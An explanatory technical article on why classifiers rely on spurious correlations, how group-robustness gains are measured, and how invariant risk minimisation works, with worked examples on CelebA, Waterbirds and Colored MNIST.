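# Invariant risk minimisation and spectral decoupling: how much do they reduce reliance on spurious correlations?

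## What is a spurious correlation, and why do classifiers rely on one?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The property is called a spurious feature. Classifiers, the programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, pick up such features easily. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) mentions ImageNet, a large photo collection in which freight cars tend to appear with graffiti. A network trained on such photos may report a freight car when the picture shows only graffiti.

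Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and spectral decoupling (SD) change the quantity that training minimises to try to prevent classifiers from relying on spurious correlations.

### Ordinary training

The usual example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), the paper that introduced IRM. It uses a hypothetical set of photos in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these photos fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

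Nothing in the training malfunctioned. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples, measures how wrong the classifier is on each one, and adjusts the classifier to make the average as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the classifier and ℓ the loss function that measures the error. No term in the formula depends on whether a feature will still predict the label next year or in another country. If background colour helps tell cows from camels in these n photos, using it lowers the average loss.

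A network does not produce the word "cow" directly. It gives each class a raw score, the logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes a single logit z is enough. Let positive values mean cow and negative values camel, with larger values in either direction meaning more confidence, and write y = +1 for a real cow and y = −1 for a real camel. The most common loss for classification, cross-entropy, is then

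ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·z))

The loss on a photo of a cow is 0.69 at a logit of 0, 0.13 at a logit of 2, and below 0.01 at a logit of 5. It never reaches zero, so a larger logit on the correct side always lowers the loss a little further. But the gradient, which determines how an example changes the network, also shrinks. At a logit of 5 it is about one seventy-fifth of its size at 0. If the grass alone has already brought the logit to 5, the photo contributes very little to learning what a cow looks like. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), the paper that introduced spectral decoupling, is named after this effect.

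Developers normally test a classifier on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. The test photos therefore have grass behind the cows as often as the training photos do, so the shortcut still works and the classifier scores well. In data from elsewhere, the link between cows and grass may be weaker, absent or reversed.

Arjovsky and colleagues add that random shuffling destroys useful information. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pastures, compared with 90% of those from another. This difference is a sign that grass is an unstable cue, and pooling the pictures discards it. They therefore keep the data in separate environments, each collected under one set of conditions, and the strength of the spurious correlation differs between them.

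### Hair colour in CelebA

The cows and camels are a thought experiment. For a case with real photographs, researchers often turn to CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with annotated traits. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it for a simple task: decide whether the person in the picture has blond hair. The spurious feature is gender, which CelebA records as male or female. Each combination of a label with a value of the spurious feature is a group, so the task has four groups. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the training images in each:

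| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Share blond | 24.2% | 2.0% | 14.9% |

Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 images (0.85%). The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings classified 94.8% of test images correctly overall, but only 41.1% in its worst group. The test set has 180 blond men among 19,962 images (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*), so a network could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

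More surprisingly, the same network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images even in its worst group. It had fitted the training exceptions without learning a rule that covers new ones. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial problem with one spurious feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. Their ERM model used the spurious feature to classify the majority of each class and the noise features to memorise the rest.

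### An infrequent class, a rare group and a new environment

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) identifies two overlapping problems in CelebA. The classes are imbalanced, with non-blond hair 5.7 times as common as blond, and blond men are a rare group.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to pull them apart. They write the probability of a label, given an image, as a product of three factors:

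- how strongly the core features (here the hair itself) point to the label
- how much more common the attribute (here gender) is within that class than in the data as a whole
- how common the class is

When the hair in a CelebA photo is hard to make out, the core features hardly help a classifier decide whether it is blond. From class imbalance alone, the odds are 5.7 to 1 against blond. If the face is a man's, the CelebA counts multiply those odds by 8.4, to about 48 to 1 against. If it is a woman's, the odds fall to about 3 to 1 against. A procedure that minimises average training loss ends up using these odds because they are correct for the training data.

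Balancing the classes only partly corrects the imbalance. Randomly deleting non-blond images until both classes have 24,267 would remove the factor of 5.7 but not the factor of 8.4, because about 11,700 non-blond men would remain, compared with 1,387 blond men. Hill and colleagues note more generally that balancing classes often leaves the groups within each class unbalanced.

In other datasets, some rare groups belong to classes that are not rare. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each label covers a third of the pairs, but words such as "never" and "nobody" occur mostly in contradictions. Only 1,521 of about 206,000 training pairs combine such a word with a second sentence that follows from the first. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Landbirds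 are the frequent class, with 3,682 training images, but only 184 of those have water behind the bird. A method that only helps infrequent classes would not help this group.

In a new environment, conditions have changed between training and use, as when someone photographs the cows on a beach. The training data may include no examples of the new conditions, and then there is nothing to rebalance. CelebA in its usual form contains no new environment, because blond men make up about 0.9% of both the training and test images. The failure shows up only because researchers score the groups separately.

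Researchers sometimes use groups as environments. Shrestha and colleagues, for instance, gave IRM the four CelebA groups. In the cow example, each environment holds both cows and camels, and the link between animal and background can be stronger in one environment than in another. But a group such as "blond men" has only one label and one gender, so the two can't be correlated within it.

Spurious correlations are more likely in infrequent classes, because an irrelevant feature can more easily match all of a class's examples by chance when there are few of them. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate this chance for an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is present half the time. The probability that it takes the same value in all n examples of a class is 2^(1−n). With ten examples that is 1 in 512, so among a thousand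 independent features of this kind, about two would do so by chance.

Adding examples of the other class can reveal that the correlation is accidental, up to a point. Hackstein and Bender tested this on medical images from several hospitals, with 100 examples in the infrequent class and the hospital of origin as the spurious feature. Accuracy averaged over the groups was lowest when the other class also had only 100 examples. It rose as they added more, then fell once the other class was 30 times as large as the infrequent one.

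### Why training settles on the spurious feature

Rarity can't fully explain this reliance, since cows on grass are common and every photo of a cow shows its shape. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reviews the two usual explanations. The first is that the reliable feature is only partly informative: hair may be in shadow, for example, so a classifier that also uses gender is more accurate on the training data. The second is that either feature would be enough, but the spurious one is simpler and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network) finds it first.

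Nagarajan and colleagues then show that neither condition is necessary. They divided handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, represented them so that a linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly, and added a two-valued feature to stand in for the background colour. At test time they reversed its link with the label. The stronger the link had been in training, the worse the classifier did, although it could have ignored the extra feature without losing any training accuracy. They attribute the failure to two kinds of skew created by a spurious correlation. Geometric skew, in how the data points are arranged, leads even a linear classifier trained for an unlimited time to rely on the spurious feature. Statistical skew, in how many points follow the correlation and how many break it, has this effect when training stops after a finite time.

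*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves the simplicity account in a deliberately small setting. The inputs are made of +1s and −1s, and the true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in most examples. A two-layer network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which slows further learning and keeps the true rule suppressed. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to zero where it fails. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

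The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs grow, a condition that matters for CelebA. When the share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, but it is more encouraging. The network seems to learn the true rule eventually, though it does not forget the shortcut.

More data may also help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the errors it leaves. A complicated rule shortens the total description only when it removes errors on enough examples to make up for its own length. On that view, extra data can move a network from a simple shortcut to a more complex reliable feature. But a large dataset may also lead the network to learn a complex feature that is unreliable, and in that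 case a smaller dataset is safer.

### Two strategies

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to discard the unstable feature by finding a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Spectral decoupling (SD) adds a penalty on large logits, which is meant to stop one easy feature from dominating training so that the network also learns the other predictive features.

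These aims are different and call for different standards of success. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates SD's aim with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can score perfectly on the book by following the arrows without learning chess, and it will then play badly in a game without them. Knowing about the arrows does no harm in itself, as long as the network also learns chess.

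If invariant risk minimisation (IRM) works, changing the background of a photo from grass to sand should not change the prediction, and the network should not favour "cow" over "camel" for an empty meadow. If spectral decoupling (SD) works, the network may still classify the empty meadow as "cow", but it should classify a camel standing in that meadow as "camel". In CelebA, IRM would succeed if gender no longer affected the predicted hair colour. SD would succeed if the network classified blond men as blond, even if their gender still lowered the logit for "blond" somewhat.

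## How is a gain on infrequent classes told apart from a gain on frequent ones?

A classifier may get more blond men right because it recognises blond hair better, or because it answers "blond" more readily for everyone, in which case it will also mislabel more people with dark hair. Either gain barely changes overall accuracy, because blond men are rare in CelebA. Researchers therefore report several other measures, which can rank the same two classifiers differently.

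### One change under several measures

This example uses an invented test set of 1,000 images. The spurious feature points to the correct label in typical images and to the wrong one in atypical images. Replacing ERM with a new training method changes the accuracies as shown below. Each accuracy is averaged over two training runs, so some of the counts include half an image.

| Group | Images | ERM (%) | New method (%) |
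|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent class, typical | 850 | 98 | 94 |
| Frequent class, atypical | 50 | 90 | 85 |
| Infrequent class, typical | 80 | 85 | 95 |
| Infrequent class, atypical | 20 | 40 | 70 |

n_g is the number of images in group g, and Acc_g is the share of them that the classifier labels correctly. For each class, TP is the number of its images that the classifier labels correctly, FN is the number it mislabels, and FP is the number of images from other classes that it assigns to this class.

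| Measure | Formula | ERM (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Σ n_g·Acc_g / Σ n_g | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| Accuracy on the frequent class | same, over its two groups | 97.6 | 93.5 |
| Accuracy on the infrequent class | same, over its two groups | 76.0 | 90.0 |
| Mean per-group accuracy | (1/4)·Σ Acc_g | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | smallest Acc_g | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Majority/minority difference | accuracy on typical − accuracy on atypical images | 21.2 | 13.4 |
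| Macro F1 | mean over classes of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 87.1 | 84.3 |

The new method gets 14 more images of the infrequent class right and 36.5 fewer of the frequent class. Average accuracy shows only the net loss of 22.5 images. Per-class accuracy shows the gain and the loss separately, but it mixes typical and atypical images, so the infrequent class would also score 90% if the classifier got all 80 typical images right and only half of the 20 atypical ones.

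Mean per-group accuracy gives every group the same weight, so one atypical image of the infrequent class counts as much as 42.5 typical images of the frequent class. A ten-point gain in any group raises the mean by 2.5 points, whichever class the group belongs to. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) calls this measure unbiased accuracy, while Yang and colleagues call it adjusted accuracy. Worst-group accuracy depends only on the group with the lowest accuracy, so it would still be 70% here if the new method had lowered both frequent groups to 71%.

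Shrestha and colleagues use the majority/minority difference to see how far a classifier relies on a particular feature. If most 1s in a set of digits are green and most 2s are red, they compare accuracy on the green 1s and red 2s with accuracy on 1s and 2s in other colours. The difference can shrink because minority accuracy rises or because majority accuracy falls, and a classifier that guesses at random has no difference. In the invented example, the difference shrinks by 7.8 points, 2.8 of which come from lower accuracy on typical images.

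Macro F1 falls even though mean per-group accuracy rises, because macro F1 also penalises false positives. ERM assigns 98 images to the infrequent class, and 77.6% of those assignments are correct, which is its precision for that class. The new method assigns 148.5 images to the class with a precision of only 60.6%. Yang and colleagues also found, in real data, that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class. They name medical diagnosis as a field where this is alarming.

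Macro F1 also depends on the class mix in the test set. If the test set had 100 images of each class and the accuracy within each class stayed the same, macro F1 would rise from 86.6 to 91.7.

### Choosing how much rare groups count

Average accuracy and mean per-group accuracy are two settings of a single formula that Shrestha and colleagues use when selecting models:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

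Here p_g is the share of the data that belongs to group g. At α = 0 every group has the same weight, which gives mean per-group accuracy. At α = 1 the weights are the training frequencies. Values between 0 and 1 fall between these two, negative values favour rare groups, and values above 1 make the common groups count for even more than they do in the training data. If the training data in the invented example have the same proportions as the test set, the results are:

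| α | ERM (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 59.5 | 77.7 |
| 0 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| 0.5 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| 1 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| 2 | 97.8 | 94.0 |

The ranking of the classifiers reverses at about α = 0.65, so which one is better depends on how common the rare groups will be in deployment, or on how much errors on those groups matter.

Acc(1) equals average test accuracy only when the training and test sets have the same mix of groups. In Waterbirds the mixes differ, so Seo and Han weight each group's test accuracy by its training frequency. They call the result adjusted average accuracy. It differs from the adjusted accuracy of Yang and colleagues, which weights all groups equally.

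### Heads, tails and numbers of examples

When a dataset has thousands of groups, researchers usually sort them into a few bins. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) does this for GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. Its benchmark, GQA-OOD, keeps the original training data but scores common and rare answers separately.

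They first put questions about the same thing, such as the colour of roses, into one question group. They then keep only groups with clearly uneven answers. Their test for this is normalised entropy, which is 1 when all answers are equally common and must be below 0.9. Within each remaining group, an answer with count |a| belongs to the tail if

|a| ≤ (1 + β)·μ

where μ is the mean count per answer in that group and β is 0.2. The other answers form the head. (Kervadec and colleagues write the factor 1.2 as α, which is unrelated to the α in Acc(α).)

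Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, with the answers red (60), white (25), yellow (10) and blue (5). Its normalised entropy is 0.75, so the group is kept. The mean count is 25 and the cut-off is 30, so white falls in the tail with yellow and blue, even though white is the answer to a quarter of the questions. Red is in the head for roses but could be in the tail for violets. Tail accuracy therefore measures performance on unusual combinations of question and answer. These are closer to rare groups than to infrequent classes, and a method can improve on them without improving on any answer that is rare in the whole dataset.

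The cut-off for what counts as infrequent also matters. Kervadec and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a balanced and an unbalanced version of GQA. The model trained on unbalanced data was 1.4% worse in overall accuracy, in relative terms, but 7.7% worse on the widest tail they tried and 25.7% worse on the narrowest.

They also report the gap between head and tail accuracy as a percentage of tail accuracy. One method for reducing bias lowered this gap from 16.6% to 12.0%, but tail accuracy fell from 42.1% to 30.8% and head accuracy from 49.1% to 34.5%. Shrestha and colleagues summarise GQA-OOD results with the mean of head and tail accuracy, which would have shown this drop but can also rise when only head accuracy improves.

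Another way to form bins is to count training examples. Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022), in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, train classifiers on several kinds of picture at once, such as photos and cartoons. They count the examples for each combination of class and kind of picture:

- many-shot: more than 100 training examples
- medium-shot: 20 to 100
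- few-shot: fewer than 20
- zero-shot: none

Accuracy in a bin is the share of its test images that the model classifies correctly. Horses may be many-shot among cartoons and few-shot among photos, so a few-shot gain is not always a gain on an infrequent class. Each bin also contains both images where a spurious feature helps the model and images where it misleads it. A combination of class and domain with few examples is not always hard. On one of the five datasets, ERM scored 98.0% on few-shot combinations and 97.1% on many-shot ones.

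### How a moved threshold imitates better features

A two-class classifier normally has its decision threshold at a logit of 0. If positive logits mean the infrequent class, lowering the threshold to −1 changes the prediction from the frequent class to the infrequent one for every image with a logit between −1 and 0, even though the network is unchanged.

Suppose this band contains 34 typical and 2.5 atypical images of the frequent class, which become errors, and 8 typical and 6 atypical images of the infrequent class, which become correct. The four accuracies then go from 98, 90, 85 and 40 percent to 94, 85, 95 and 70 percent. These changes produce every number in the tables above, although the network has learned nothing new.

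A model trained with ERM favours the frequent class, so shifting its predictions toward the infrequent class can have a large effect. In CelebA, photos of people who aren't blond outnumber photos of blond people 5.7 to 1. When a photo is unclear, this imbalance alone lowers the logit for "blond" by ln 5.7, or about 1.7. Moving the decision threshold from 0 to −1.7 cancels the effect of the imbalance.

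Seo and Han measured how much can be gained in this way. They took trained networks and, without changing the features, multiplied each class's score by a constant and chose the class with the largest result. If the scores are probabilities and there are two classes, multiplying the infrequent class's score by s lowers the logit threshold by ln s. They picked the constants on validation images with known groups, which took a few seconds. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for plain ERM rose from 34.5% to 82.8%. Mean per-group accuracy rose from 77.7% to 91.2%, with constants chosen separately for that measure.

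Other corrections go a little further but still keep the features that ERM has learned. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that ERM's logits were consistently shifted between groups. They corrected this with a threshold that depends on the spurious feature, which requires knowing that feature for each new image. They also tried freezing the network and retraining only its last layer, which can reduce the weight of a spurious feature as well as move the threshold. They found both corrections competitive with methods that change the whole of training.

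Yang and colleagues found a similar result on a larger scale. They rebalanced the data either while the network learned its features or only while it learned the final classifier. Where spurious correlation or class imbalance was the main problem, rebalancing for the classifier clearly raised worst-group accuracy, but rebalancing for the features did not. Where some attributes were simply rare, better features helped a little, but rebalancing for the classifier did not.

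### Telling the two apart

A gain from moving the decision threshold can still be useful. But anyone can shift the threshold of an ERM network without retraining it, so a new training method should do better than an ERM network with a shifted threshold.

The most direct comparison adjusts ERM's decision threshold. In the invented example, one would use validation images to find the threshold at which ERM matches the new method's 93.5% accuracy on the frequent class. If ERM then also matches the new method's 90% on the infrequent class, the new method has achieved no more than a threshold shift would. If ERM reaches only 82%, a threshold shift does not account for the other eight points, and better features would be a natural explanation.

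Seo and Han make this comparison over the whole range of thresholds. Their measure, robust coverage, is the area under the curve of the best worst-group (or mean per-group) accuracy a model can reach at each level of average accuracy. It changes the ranking of some well-known methods on CelebA. JTT, which trains a second network with extra weight on the images that a first one got wrong, has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (75.1% against 34.5%) but lower robust coverage (77.3 against 83.0). Group DRO, which needs group labels to train on the worst group's loss, has a robust coverage of 87.3, so a threshold shift doesn't fully explain its advantage over ERM.

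Separate accuracies for all four groups can also rule out a pure threshold shift. Lowering the threshold can't raise accuracy in any group of the frequent class or lower it in any group of the infrequent class. A classifier that relies less on the spurious feature should improve on atypical images in both classes, perhaps while losing some accuracy on typical images in both. In the invented example, accuracy falls in both frequent groups and rises in both infrequent groups, as it could under a threshold shift, so the group accuracies alone can't show whether the classifier relies less on the spurious feature.

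AUROC, one of the measures that Yang and colleagues report, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random image of one class gets a higher logit for that class than a random image of the other class. In the invented test set, 76% of such pairs consist of two typical images, so AUROC, like average accuracy, mostly reflects performance on typical images. Computing it for atypical images alone would be more informative. Where researchers can edit the images, they can also put the same animal on grass and on sand and compare the logits, since the difference between them doesn't depend on the threshold either.

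### Why small tails need several runs

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, and a different seed gives a somewhat different network. Changing the seed hardly affects average accuracy but can greatly change accuracy in a small group. Over three runs of ERM on CelebA, Seo and Han found a standard deviation of 0.4 points in average accuracy and 6.1 points in worst-group accuracy. For ERM on a dataset of everyday objects, Yang, Wang and Katabi report standard deviations of 0.2 points for many-shot combinations and 7.2 for zero-shot ones. If each method is run only once, a five-point difference in such a group may come from the seed.

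Small test sets make measured accuracy uncertain, and running more seeds doesn't remove that uncertainty. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent images is √(p(1−p)/n). With 70% accuracy on the 20 atypical images of the infrequent class, the standard error is about 10 points, and a single image changes the score by 5 points. With 94% accuracy on the 850 typical images of the frequent class, it is 0.8 points. Because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy measurements, it also tends to be below the true accuracy of the worst group, especially when there are many small groups.

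Tail accuracy varies much less between runs when the tail has enough test cases. The GQA-OOD test set has 1,063 tail questions. Over at least four seeds, Kervadec and colleagues found that a standard model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on the tail and 1.1 on the head. Shrestha and colleagues compared IRM and SD on both CelebA and GQA-OOD, but ran each method only once per dataset because of the computation required. Small differences between methods in those results could therefore be due to chance.

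## How does invariant risk minimisation try to discard spurious features?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to ignore any feature whose relation to the label varies between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the idea with a small regression problem that can be solved exactly.

### A regression with one stable coefficient

The problem has three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance s

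Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, a cause of Y, and X₂, an effect of Y. For example, Y might be the temperature of a room, X₁ the heater setting and X₂ the reading on a thermometer. The thermometer reading predicts the room's temperature better than the heater setting does, but only until someone moves the thermometer outside.

There are two training environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

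| Inputs used | Coefficient | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | on X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | on X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | on X₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both | on X₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. It is also the least accurate in training, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Either regression that uses X₂ has an error just below 1.

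ERM therefore relies on X₂. Trained on equal amounts of data from the two environments, it predicts 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a new environment in which X₂ is always one million. There, ERM predicts about 937,500 whatever Y is, while the rule "predict X₁" works as well as before.

Minimising the error in the worst training environment doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. In the example, minimising any such average gives X₂ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952.

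### The two-level problem

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues call w a classifier even in regression.) Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. IRM then solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rₑ than w.

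The constraint separates IRM from ERM. In the regression example, a representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies it, because w = 1 is optimal in both environments. A representation that keeps only X₂ doesn't, because the optimal w is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. A representation that discards both inputs also satisfies the constraint, since the best prediction is then zero everywhere, but its errors are 20 and 40, so the first line of the problem rules it out.

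For squared error and cross-entropy, this condition is equivalent to requiring that the average label among inputs that Φ maps to the same value be the same in every environment. For example, if Φ encodes only whether a photo has a green background, the share of cows among photos with green backgrounds would have to be the same in both countries.

### From the principle to IRMv1

The constraint contains its own optimisation, so the problem has two levels. Checking Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment, and this search must be repeated at every training step because Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version, IRMv1, in four steps.

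"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty. It adds λ·D to the loss for each environment, where D measures how far w is from being optimal in that environment and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Second, they choose D. The obvious choice is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. Suppose the representation in the regression example is (X₁, k·X₂), and w uses only the first entry. The right answer is k = 0. For any other k, however small, the environment's best classifier can undo the shrinking by giving the second entry a huge weight. An alternative is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is zero exactly when w is optimal. With s = 10, and leaving out a constant factor in the gradient, the two measures are:

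| k | Squared distance to the best classifier | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the distance would push k away from its correct value of zero. Arjovsky and colleagues use the squared gradient instead, because it falls smoothly as k approaches zero.

The third step fixes w so that training cannot remove the penalty just by rescaling. Halving Φ and doubling w, for example, would leave every prediction unchanged but cut the penalty to a quarter. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that w can be the number 1. Φ then becomes the entire network, and its output is the logit.

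Fourth, they apply the same penalty to other losses, such as cross-entropy. This gives IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the logits slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. If more confident predictions would reduce the loss in one environment and less confident predictions would reduce it in another, no single scale is best for both, so the penalty can't be zero.

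In the regression example, this is enough to find the right answer. For a predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂, the derivative is zero when

s·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

With one environment, a curve of pairs (a, b) satisfies the equation, including the least-squares solution that relies on X₂. With two environments that have different values of s, both the bracket and b² must be zero. That leaves b = 0 with a = 0 or a = 1, and a = 1 has the lower ordinary loss.

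Arjovsky and colleagues also tested a larger version, with ten causes, ten effects and three environments. They varied it in eight ways, for instance by adding hidden variables or mixing the inputs. IRM estimated the coefficients most accurately in all eight, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

### Colored MNIST

For a test with neural networks, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each image in three steps:

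1. They gave digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. They flipped the label with a probability of 25%.
3. They coloured the digit red or green. Colour agrees with the flipped label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

The 25% noise makes the shape of the digit the weaker clue in training. A classifier that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time in any environment, while one that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The accuracies were:

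| Classifier | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.57 | 14.56 |
| IRM | 70.93 | 66.10 |
| ERM trained on greyscale images | 73.52 | 72.90 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

The greyscale network can't use colour, so it serves as a reference for what a network of this kind can learn from shape. IRM closes most of the gap between ERM and this reference, but loses nearly 16 points of training accuracy.

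The two labels are about equally common, so the result is not evidence about infrequent classes. The improvement is on images whose colour usually goes with the other label in training, which make up 15% of the training images and 90% of the test images.

*Fishr* (2021), which proposes a different penalty, repeats the experiment and adds a test on grey digits. Averaged over ten runs, test accuracy on the recoloured digits was 14.0% for ERM and 65.6% for IRM, close to the original figures. On grey digits, the ERM network scored 71.0% and the IRM network 66.1%. The ERM network had therefore learned to recognise the digits slightly better than the IRM network had, but it failed the coloured test because it gave colour more weight than shape. IRM succeeded here by reducing the weight on colour, and its nearly equal scores on grey and recoloured digits suggest that little of that weight remained.

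The choice of hyperparameters favoured IRM over ERM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, but drew IRM's at random and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The search covered 50 trials, and the selected settings had a λ of about 91,257, which took effect only at step 190.

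The 66.10% therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a network that mostly ignores colour, but not that someone without access to the test environment would have picked that network. Selecting on the test environment later became normal for this dataset. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) calls it the standard and adds that previous work had also chosen hyperparameter ranges by looking at test performance.

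### The penalty worked by hand

A simplified version of Colored MNIST shows why the size of λ matters a great deal. Kamath and colleagues replace each image with two binary features, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour.

A colour-only predictor gives a logit of c to the label that the colour suggests. In an environment where colour agrees with the label with probability p, its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^c) − p·c. Multiplying the logit by w and differentiating at w = 1 gives the gradient

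c·(σ(c) − p), where σ(c) = 1/(1 + e^(−c))

σ(c) is the predictor's confidence. The gradient is zero only if the confidence equals p (or if c = 0). Since p is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, no colour-only predictor with a non-zero logit escapes the penalty.

ERM would give a confidence of 0.85, or a logit of 1.73. Lower confidence would then reduce the loss in the first environment, while higher confidence would reduce it in the second. The two gradients are +0.087 and −0.087, so their squares add up to 0.0150.

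A shape-only predictor is right 75% of the time in both environments. With a logit of ln 3 (about 1.10), its confidence is exactly 0.75. Both gradients are then zero, so the penalty is zero at any λ. Its loss is 0.562 per environment, or 1.125 in total.

With colour alone, the loss at a logit of 1.73 is 0.845 in total. Colour therefore has a lead of 0.279, and the penalty has to make this up. The colour-only predictor can also lower its penalty a little by reducing its logit. With the best logit for each λ, the totals are:

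| λ | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 1.125 |
| 20 | 1.132 | 1.125 |
| 100 | 1.381 | 1.125 |

The predictor that uses shape has the lower total loss once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 19.5. At λ = 100, the best colour-only predictor has a logit of about 0.014, so it is barely better than a coin toss, which has a total loss of 1.386.

This comparison leaves out predictors that use both features, as a real network can. ERM's best mixture gives a logit of 2.83 when shape and colour agree and follows colour with a logit of 0.64 when they disagree. Its loss totals 0.709, or 0.35 per environment, close to the training loss of 0.36 that *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports for ERM networks on one version of Colored MNIST. Its squared gradients sum to only 0.0067, so shape alone has a lower penalised loss than this particular mixture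 only when λ is above 62. Because the mixture always follows colour, it gets 90% of the test images wrong if the labels' colours are reversed and the noise is ignored.

No finite λ removes colour completely in this simplified problem, though the best predictor uses less of it as λ rises. This is because adding a small amount of colour to the shape-only predictor lowers the loss in proportion to that amount, but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square.

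### Why the penalty starts late

A very large λ also causes a problem. An untrained network has logits near zero, and a logit of zero has a gradient of zero with respect to w, so the network's penalty is close to zero, as it is for the shape-only solution.

To get from one to the other using shape alone, the network has to raise the logit from 0 to 1.10. Roughly halfway, at a logit of about 0.52, the squared gradients add up to 0.0082. Multiplying by λ gives a negligible penalty of 0.16 at λ = 20, but a penalty of about 745 at λ = 91,257. Going all the way reduces the loss by only 0.26, so a network that starts with the full penalty is likely to stay near zero.

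*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports that IRMv1 with a plain penalty ended with a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data. This is ln 2, the loss of a predictor that gives both labels a probability of one half.

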